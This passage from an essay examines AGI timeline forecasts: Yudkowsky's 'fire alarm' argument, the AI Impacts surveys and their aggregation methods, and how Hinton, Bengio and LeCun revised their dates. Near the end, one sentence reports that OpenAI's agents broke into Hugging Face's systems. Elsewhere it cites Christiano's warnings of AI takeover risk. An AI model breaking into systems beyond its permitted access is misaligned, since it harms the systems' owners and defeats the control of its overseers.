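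The coverage broke the promise of anonymity and dropped much of the uncertainty. A child alive in 2015 might easily live until the 2090s, whereas a generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so the headline brought the date forward by perhaps half a century. It also left out Russell's view that the date depended on breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. Other reporters were no more careful. In Youth Time's *Will machines overtake humans or modern robots are less dangerous than 2-year-old*, which apparently describes the same meeting, Russell predicts that robots will overtake humans "during the near future".

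The Youth Time article gives some support to Russell's memory, because its reporter named him as the source of a forecast made at Davos. The article doesn't mention a confidentiality rule, though, and Russell also spoke at Davos on a panel that the press quoted freely. Carter, who covered that panel for the news agency AFP, included no timeline. He opened with Russell's claim that researchers had already built robots that could do a complete cycle of laundry, except for finding the missing sock. That claim was also bold, but it seems to have caused Russell no trouble.

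Russell became more careful with journalists after this experience, as his rule about Terminator pictures shows, but he did not avoid publicity. Fortson points out that he was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. An expert might reasonably refuse to answer the question again after such an experience, even in private, but Russell gave Ford the same forecast under his own name three years after the incident. His confidential and public answers were therefore the same, even though his is the most detailed story we have about the harm of giving a timeline.

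### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe, thinks the silence of respected researchers tells us very little about how far away AGI is. His argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time. Those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded. If each student had independently had a 75 per cent chance of responding, this would have happened in less than 2 per cent of groups (0.25³).

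Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but it gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

He then argues that AGI will never have such an alarm:

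1. Important inventions often look decades away to the inventors themselves until shortly before they arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903.
2. The people who know most determine when an invention arrives. Everyone else knows less than they do, so to them it looks further away than it is.
3. Researchers judge the difficulty of AGI by how hard their own work feels with current tools. Work at the frontier always feels hard, and better tools will make today's hard problems easy.
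4. Every impressive result is open to dispute. The first tasks machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty we had most overestimated, so a sceptic can always say that chess, for example, turned out not to need much intelligence.

If all this is right, most researchers will call AGI distant whether or not it is. For example, 95 per cent of them might say so if it were fifty years away, and 90 per cent if it were ten. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and then hears a researcher call AGI distant, should lower the probability of ten years from 50 per cent to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 per cent. The statement therefore provides almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive, even if every researcher who makes it is sincere.

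Yudkowsky also doubts that the confident sceptics had thought about it much. At a conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, when the best programs were scoring 50 to 60 per cent. These schemas are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a program must work out what "it" refers to.

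The second prediction seems to have been right, but only just. Programs reached about 70 per cent within the two years and about 90 per cent later in 2019. That is a respectable forecast for one made on the spot. Yudkowsky argued that people who could say what would be impossible in ten years should already have had weaker predictions about the next two. This challenge is fair, and it should also apply to anyone who gives an early date.

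His history is less reliable. He cites Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction in early 1939, but a month or so later Fermi had found the neutrons himself and was briefing the Navy. The discovery gave those physicists something close to a warning almost four years before the first reactor. Yudkowsky also chose examples in which the experts were too pessimistic. He admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but he says little about Simon, whose twenty-year prediction was too optimistic.

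### Replies, and the talk after 2022

Readers noticed the omission. In a 2017 MetaFilter discussion titled *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one asked whether AI hadn't had the opposite problem, since it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay helps to explain how both things could happen. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a one, you should expect to need twenty more rolls, however many you have already made. Someone who thinks AGI has a one in twenty chance of arriving each year can likewise honestly say "about twenty years" every year until it comes. But after enough years without AGI, they should doubt the one in twenty. If that had been the true chance from 1957 to 2016, the probability of sixty years without AGI would have been only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. At one in a hundred a year,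 it would have been 55 per cent. The long record of failure therefore gave researchers a good reason to lower their estimates, beyond protecting their reputations.

One reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, objected to his suggestion that the crucial advance might already exist unseen. She agreed that this was possible, but said that seeing no evidence of an advance is weak evidence that there isn't one. Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Researchers could perhaps agree in advance on a milestone and on what they would do when AI reached it. Yudkowsky would probably expect them to argue about the milestone once AI had passed it.

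People had proposed that AI would be close to human level when it could win at chess or Go, pass the Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human) or create art. AI has now done these things without any general agreement that AGI is imminent, according to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on a question-and-answer site. Yudkowsky had written that sceptics would be persuaded only when an AI seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", which he equated with its already being AGI. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a commenter remarked that it did seem pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was therefore AGI. Most researchers did not think it was.

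Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting that, until AGI arrived, people would never be able to call it imminent without fear of looking stupid. After 2022, heads of AI companies, well-known professors and politicians talked openly about AGI arriving within a few years, and most of them kept their reputations. No agreed sign had appeared, and Brooks and others still disagreed with them, so people don't seem to need an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense before they can speak. It may be enough for a few respected colleagues to speak first. Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might become so blatant "very soon before the end" that people would feel free to say AGI was ten years off, which makes his prediction hard to refute until we know when the end is.

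ChatGPT gave researchers new evidence about AGI and also made the subject respectable, and either could have changed what they said in public. The change does not by itself show that many of them had privately expected AGI all along. If they had been silent mostly out of fear, we would expect many to say that they had believed it for years. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most famous of those who spoke up, said instead that they had changed their minds.

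## What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, suggest that most AI researchers weren't hiding a belief that human-level AI would arrive soon, though many may not have had a settled view. Pollsters have questioned the field since the 1970s, and AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to researchers four times since 2016. If many researchers had long expected human-level AI soon and kept quiet out of fear, anonymous surveys from before ChatGPT should have shown it.

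An anonymous survey removes the risk to a researcher's reputation, because nobody can connect a date with the person who gave it. Researchers also don't have to cite published evidence, as they normally would, because someone who enters "2035" on a form isn't asserting it as a scientist.

Even in an anonymous survey, a respondent may have no view of her own or may defer to a famous colleague. If she expects the results to make headlines, she can exaggerate at no risk to herself. Researchers who think it wrong to guess can ignore the invitation, which leaves their views out of the results.

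### Early polls

In a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41 per cent of respondents thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would. Most of the people in Michie's poll in the early 1970s had also expected a long wait.

Survey answers depend partly on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom approached about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this an even chance by 2040. The median was also 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, but 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI authors, 29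 of whom replied. People who go to AGI conferences presumably think AGI is worth pursuing, which may explain their earlier date. Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and let Müller and Bostrom print his complaint that the questionnaire was biased.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom's surveys gave a false picture of the field. In 2016 he asked the AAAI's fellows, a group of its most distinguished members, when they expected superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni concluded in MIT Technology Review that 92.5 per cent of the respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable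 horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Bostrom's worry did not depend on superintelligence being near. Etzioni's categories were also too coarse to support his conclusion. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same category, more than 25 years away, as one who expected it in 2500. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave human-level machines an even chance by 2050, which was 34 years away in 2016, so most of them would probably have chosen that category too. The two polls therefore hardly contradict each other. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed mainly about whether something more than 25 years away is worth worrying about now, which neither poll could settle.

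### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asks them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells them to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They are also told to ignore how long people would take to adopt the machines, and to assume that nothing badly disrupts science in the meantime. AI Impacts separately asks about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

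| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each question went to only some of the respondents, so the full automation dates are based on fewer answers than the table suggests. Only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016.

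The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that the expected wait had shortened by about eight years, but six of those were the years between the surveys. She gave the date as 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060. AI Impacts finished collecting the 2022 answers by early August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the next survey in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the forecast date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

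Anonymous surveys can help show whether researchers changed their minds or had been afraid to give early dates in public. The anonymous answers stayed near 2060 until the summer of 2022 and then moved earlier. If researchers had been hiding early dates out of fear, those answers should have been early all along. The shift fits Hinton's and Bengio's accounts of changing their own minds. A minority could still have kept early dates to themselves before 2022, but most of the field could not have done so unless they also hid their views from the survey.

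The 2023 round also surveyed researchers from four more publication venues. Their opinions might have been different, but respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

The expected date for HLMI may have changed partly because some researchers found an early date easier to take seriously once other people were discussing one. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If researchers had mainly learned how capable the new systems were, we might expect those dates to have moved more. However, most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move than the HLMI date did.

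For the fourth round, in December 2024, AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought 21 months earlier.

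AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample was drawn. The heads of these companies have given some of the earliest public dates, so including more of their staff might have made the average date earlier. That is a guess, because employees may not share their bosses' views.

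### An average of curves

The headline dates come from a calculation that is easy to misread. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, say how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half say how likely it is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Similar questions about narrower tasks use 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

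AI Impacts then fits a curve, F(t), to each person's three points, giving the probability that HLMI is feasible within t years. The curves are gamma distributions, which start at zero today and rise towards 1. Each has only two adjustable numbers, its shape and its scale, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points, and AI Impacts uses the closest fit. Because every curve eventually approaches 1, none can fully represent the view that HLMI may never come. AI Impacts records an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

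The combined forecast is the average height of all n curves:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year when this average reaches 0.5.

Suppose one respondent gives HLMI a 90 per cent chance by 2040 and another gives it 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, but a newspaper that reported that experts think it is a toss-up would misrepresent both respondents, who are nearly sure of opposite outcomes. The real answers are also widely scattered, so we shouldn't assume that the researchers all think 2042 is about right.

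The early part of the combined curve is even harder to interpret. In 2023 it showed a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027. The figure would be the same if every respondent thought the chance was one in ten, or if a tenth of them were certain and the rest thought it impossible. A government might prepare in much the same way in either case, but anyone who wants to know what researchers believe needs the individual curves.

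AI Impacts could have combined the answers differently. Suppose three respondents think HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already, and that it has an even chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 200 years respectively. The average of these three dates is 77 years away and the middle one is 20 years away. Averaging the curves instead means finding the t at which

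[2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/200)] / 3 = 0.5,

because each term is one person's probability that HLMI hasn't arrived after t years. The answer is about 25 years. All three methods are reasonable summaries of the same three opinions, though a single extreme answer has far more effect on the first than on the others.

The form of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

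### Every task but not every job

In the 2024 round, the forecast date for full automation of jobs was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. In each earlier round, the gap was more than 60 years. Yet full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks and HLMI could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they offer several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, respondents consider four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further off. Respondents may also be more likely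 to think of physical work when they read "occupation" than when they read "task". Some may predict when employers will actually replace people, although the question tells them not to. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The blogger thezvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may expect people to bar machines from at least one job somewhere. If so, the respondents were forecasting law and custom, and their answers would be weak evidence of what machines will be able to do.

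Whatever the reason, asking about occupations rather than tasks moves the date from 2042 to 2098. That 56-year gap is almost three times the 19 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2016 and 2024, a period in which AI changed enormously. A newspaper could report either 2042 or 2098 as the date when researchers expect machines to outdo people, and cite the same survey. Grace acknowledged this in 2022, when she called her headline figure "complicated" and said that it was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

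People whose answers change when a question is reworded may not have had a settled view. In 2023, also, only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. And 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance of HLMI existing within 20 years than within ten, so AI Impacts removed those answers.

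The same researchers may also give quite different forecasts when asked again. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 participants, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The group's combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant, because the group was small. A few years later, the field's forecasts moved in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates.

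So the exact dates are not very reliable, but the direction of change after 2022 is more so, because it doesn't depend on how the question was worded. Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast dates for both HLMI and full automation became earlier. In 2023, even the version of the HLMI question that produces later dates gave a shorter wait than the combined figure from 2022.

Wording has a similar effect when surveys ask about danger. In another study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question first gave examples of unlikely events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for asking directly for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Half of the respondents in 2023 gave at least 5 per cent. Responsible AI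 UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of researchers in a different survey named a threat to human existence when asked what worried them most. Either result alone would give a poor idea of what researchers think, but both can be right, since a person can think there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation.

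### People who don't answer

About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and about 10 per cent in 2024. The people who didn't reply could in principle change the result completely. In 2023 the respondents' average probability of HLMI by 2047 was 50 per cent. If everyone who didn't reply thought it impossible by then, the average for all the people contacted would be 0.15 × 50, or 7.5 per cent. If they were all certain of it, the average would be 7.5 + 85, or 92.5 per cent. Neither extreme is realistic. If the people who didn't reply averaged 40 per cent, the overall average would be 41.5 per cent, and it would reach 50 per cent somewhat later than 2047.

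Grace and colleagues checked who was missing by looking up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely. Roughly one in ten of the highly cited authors replied. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put it more mildly, writing that most groups responded at similar rates.

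The shortage of highly cited researchers probably doesn't change the forecast date much, because citation count had no significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. But this was measured only among people who replied, and highly cited researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't.

Region made more difference. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to reply. If they had replied at the same rate as everyone else, the survey would presumably have given a slightly earlier date.

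Critics of the series have argued that a low response rate makes the numbers close to worthless, because people who care about advanced AI are the most likely to take part. Grace replied in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, that AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach at the chosen venues rather than choosing experts itself. It keeps its invitations vague about the subject and has tried to raise the response rate with payments and repeated reminders. In 2023 it offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a trial showed that more people replied when offered payment.

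Her reply answers part of the objection. Since fewer than one in twelve respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would come, enthusiasts can't have made up most of the sample. But the invitations linked to earlier rounds, so anyone curious could find out what the survey was about. And a scientist who objects on principle to putting a date on an invention nobody knows how to make won't change their mind for $50. We can't tell whether such scientists would give later dates than the respondents, because some would refuse to name a date.

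Respondents could skip nearly all of the survey's questions, but on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. By comparison, 18 of Martin Ford's 23 interviewees, or 78 per cent, gave him a date for AGI. It seems that most researchers who agree to take a survey will give a number when they can do so privately. The question they skipped most often was one version of a question about when their own profession, AI researcher, would be fully automatable. Nearly a tenth left it blank.

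### Panels with other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly asks for forecasts from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It defines AGI as a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

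People can easily quote the 2050 without the condition. If there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes by then, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The year by which AGI is as likely as not must be later. (This is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.)

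The panel also made forecasts that we can check soon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. On both questions, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, who most surveys assume are the right people to ask.

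Some of the panel's other questions asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers rather than give their own views, and the two can easily be confused. The institute had reported one such result as a 23 per cent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, restated the result to match the question after a reader complained in the comments. The average expert had expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. Someone certain that progress will be slow might give that answer if she expects 23 per cent of her colleagues to misjudge it.

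In a survey for an AAAI panel on the future of AI research, which reported in 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The panel noted that AGI has no formal definition or agreed test. The survey covered methods, not dates, so this result does not imply a long timeline, though news reports can make it sound like one. Someone who expects a new idea to produce AGI in 2032 would agree on this question with someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

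In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent (23 people) thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent (25) expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent (20) expected it in three to five. About two thirds therefore thought AGI was already here or no more than five years away. Since 52.4 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery, at least some of them must expect that discovery soon.

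| Survey | What the machine must do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2040 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Even chance by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than nine in ten professionals | Even chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
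| Cybernews, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person | 22 per cent say it exists, 44 per cent expect it within five years |

Definitions explain some of these differences, since the Cybernews respondents were asked about the least demanding kind of machine and gave the earliest dates. They can't explain all of them, because AI Impacts set a stricter standard than the Forecasting Research Institute and still got an earlier date. Its machine must also do physical work, and do it cheaply, and its survey took place more than a year before the institute's. The institute's experts may have been more cautious, or they may have allowed time for the panel to agree that AGI had arrived.

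Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown which dates to believe, either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted 2025 progress slightly better than people who expected it sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who expect the same test scores next year can still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive.

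### Anonymous and public answers

None of these surveys compares what the same researchers say anonymously with what they say in public. Most of the public dates that people remember come from company leaders and famous critics, while the survey dates come from thousands of published researchers who have rarely or never given an interview. Portfolio mentions that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies. This shows that the two groups differ, but not whether members of either group keep some of their views private.

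Anonymous forecasts are not always earlier than public ones. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of the idea that chatbots would lead to human-level intelligence, posted that reaching it "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the post among its sources. In December 2024 the anonymous respondents to AI Impacts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 18 years. HLMI is a demanding standard, so the two forecasts may be closer than they look, but LeCun's was at least no later than the anonymous one.

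In the anonymous answers, respondents' time in the field made no significant difference to their HLMI forecasts. Stark similarly found that anonymous economists did not grow bolder with experience. If senior researchers do turn out to be bolder than junior ones in public, the difference is therefore less likely to come from their beliefs and may instead reflect concern for reputation.

AI Impacts also asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Forty-four per cent said not much, 46 per cent said a moderate amount and 10 per cent said a lot. If most researchers secretly expected HLMI soon and thought hardly anyone else did, we would expect more of them to report a lot of disagreement. But the answers don't show the direction of disagreement, so they can't rule out a milder misunderstanding of what other researchers think.

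AI Impacts promised to anonymise the answers to its 2023 survey, but hundreds of participants agreed to be thanked by name. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, has discussed the future of AI in public many times. The released answers carry no names, so readers can't check whether the dates he gave in the survey match what he has said in public. With the participants' permission, somebody could compare their survey answers with their public statements.

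An experiment would be better still, because people who give permission may be the ones with nothing to hide. AI Impacts already randomly assigns the version of a question each person sees. It could also randomly promise some people anonymity and tell the rest that their forecasts will appear under their names. If fear for their reputations makes researchers give later dates, the named group should give later dates than the anonymous one. If it makes them say nothing, fewer of the named group should reply.

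## Famous scientists and forecasters, and those who defer to them

An anonymous survey protects researchers who have unusual views, but it doesn't show whether they borrowed those views from someone else. If many respondents trust the same few people, the survey counts those people's views many times.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are among the people researchers might trust most. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and newspapers call them godfathers of AI. They have known each other for decades, and LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that people may lose control of AI, while LeCun has called the idea that AI will take over the world preposterous.

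### Hinton changes his date

In 2015 Hinton told The New Yorker that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". A year later he told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, deep learning would read scans better than radiologists could. Hospitals went on hiring radiologists, and in 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

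His view of human-level AI changed in early 2023. That March he told CBS that until recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that he now thought it might be 20 or less. In May he told The New York Times that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. Then he posted a new forecast of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His earlier published date of 2070 was 48 years away in 2022, which fits both descriptions of his former view.

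Hinton gave reasons for the change. He had assumed that making neural networks more like brains would make them cleverer, but he came to suspect that digital machines already learn in a better way. Many copies of one model can each study different material and then copy their connection strengths to one another to share what they learned, which people cannot do. He was also impressed that one of Google's models could explain why a joke was funny. Colleagues can examine these arguments, but they don't imply that AI will surpass people in 5 to 20 years rather than 50.

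He left Google in the same month, at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", that Google had acted very responsibly, and that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, a Romanian report, reduces all this to a fear of killer robots. His explanation suggests that he would have held something back if he had stayed, though probably not his timeline, since he had already given CBS the shorter one while he still worked at Google.

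By December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the risk that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Speaking to the BBC that month, he cited other people's opinions on when AI would become smarter than people, saying that most experts expected it within probably the next 20 years.

### How eighteen months reached Dublin

In November 2026 Hinton passed on Paul Christiano's forecast to the leaders of the European Union. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and meaningful risks within six to twelve months.

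Hinton said on 11 November that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, but that Christiano's lectures suggested it could happen in the next 18 months. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) quotes him as calling this terrifying and promising to tell a group of government leaders about it that Friday. He joined EU leaders at their summit in Dublin that day, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Știrile ProTV then ran a headline in which the godfather of AI warned that AI could take control of the world in three years.

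The forecast had changed as it was repeated. Christiano was talking about AI taking control, while Hinton's ten years referred to AI becoming smarter than people, which might happen without a takeover. The 18 months also differs from both periods Field quotes. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Christiano's most alarming figure, something like a coin flip, was for the chance of a takeover if nobody intervened and the laboratories built as fast as they could. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent.

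Hinton named his source, so he misled nobody. But a prime minister who had read about Christiano's lecture and then heard Hinton might easily think that two leading scientists had independently reached the same conclusion, when Hinton was repeating Christiano's estimate.

Hinton himself gave a wider range, saying on the American television programme Firing Line that AI could become more intelligent than people in three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). In an interview on 6 October, he had said that perhaps only one or two years remained to prepare regulation and safety tests. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) correctly reports this as a deadline for preparation, but people could easily repeat it as a date for superintelligence.

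### Bengio on why he didn't see it sooner

Bengio was also dismissive at first. In January 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that some people grossly overestimated the progress of AI, and that he worried more about people misusing it than about computers taking over. In an August 2023 essay about how he had changed his mind, he wrote that he had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, but now expected it in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". Few famous scientists state their confidence so precisely. His estimate leaves a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives before 2028 or has not arrived by 2043.

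In the essay, Bengio asks why he hadn't taken the dangers seriously earlier, even though he had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and some of his students had raised the subject with him. He thinks he wanted to feel good about his work. A scientist who has spent decades making machines more intelligent has a strong motive not to conclude that intelligent machines may be a disaster, and breaking with colleagues who feel the same is uncomfortable. Bengio gave a shorter version of this explanation in late 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He said that "like most humans" he had focused on the good side of his work and should have seen the most serious risks earlier.

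Bengio says that his wishes stopped him from forming the view at all, so he was not keeping it to himself. An anonymous survey in 2021 would presumably have recorded his sincere answer of decades or centuries. If many researchers were like him, surveys could not detect the problem, because those researchers had no hidden opinion to reveal.

I would be careful with this account, though. Bengio is now convinced, so he naturally sees his former opinion as a mistake that needs a psychological explanation. But there was much less evidence in 2016 that human-level AI was near, and a researcher with no emotional stake could well have said the same thing. People also tend to remember changing their minds earlier than they did. In September 2026, speaking of companies that feared losing control, Bengio told AFP that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time". The Straits Times printed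 the remark in *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* without mentioning that he had changed his mind only three years before.

When CBS News asked Bengio about timelines, he didn't give a date. He said he now expected things to go wrong earlier than he had before the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also said LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded in 2025, had changed its research programme to seek results that could matter sooner. Reorganising a laboratory takes effort, so the change is better evidence of what he believes than another interview would be. Bengio has an interest in encouraging alarm as well, since Canada and Germany gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars in September. But he published his shorter timeline two years before LawZero existed.

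### LeCun and the four-year-old

LeCun told The Verge in 2017 that in general intelligence, machines were "not even close to a rat". He was still skeptical after ChatGPT came out, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In the post I quoted earlier, from that October, he said several years if not a decade. He added that he did not really disagree with Sam Altman, who had recently written of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", except that he thought the distribution had a long tail and that things in AI almost always take longer.

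His main reason is that language models learn from text, which he thinks contains too little information about the physical world. He supports this with a calculation. A large model in 2024 trained on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 × 10⁷ bytes a second, so the child has seen

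16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

which is more than fifty times as much. LeCun concludes that somebody must find a way for machines to learn from something like video, as children do from watching the world.

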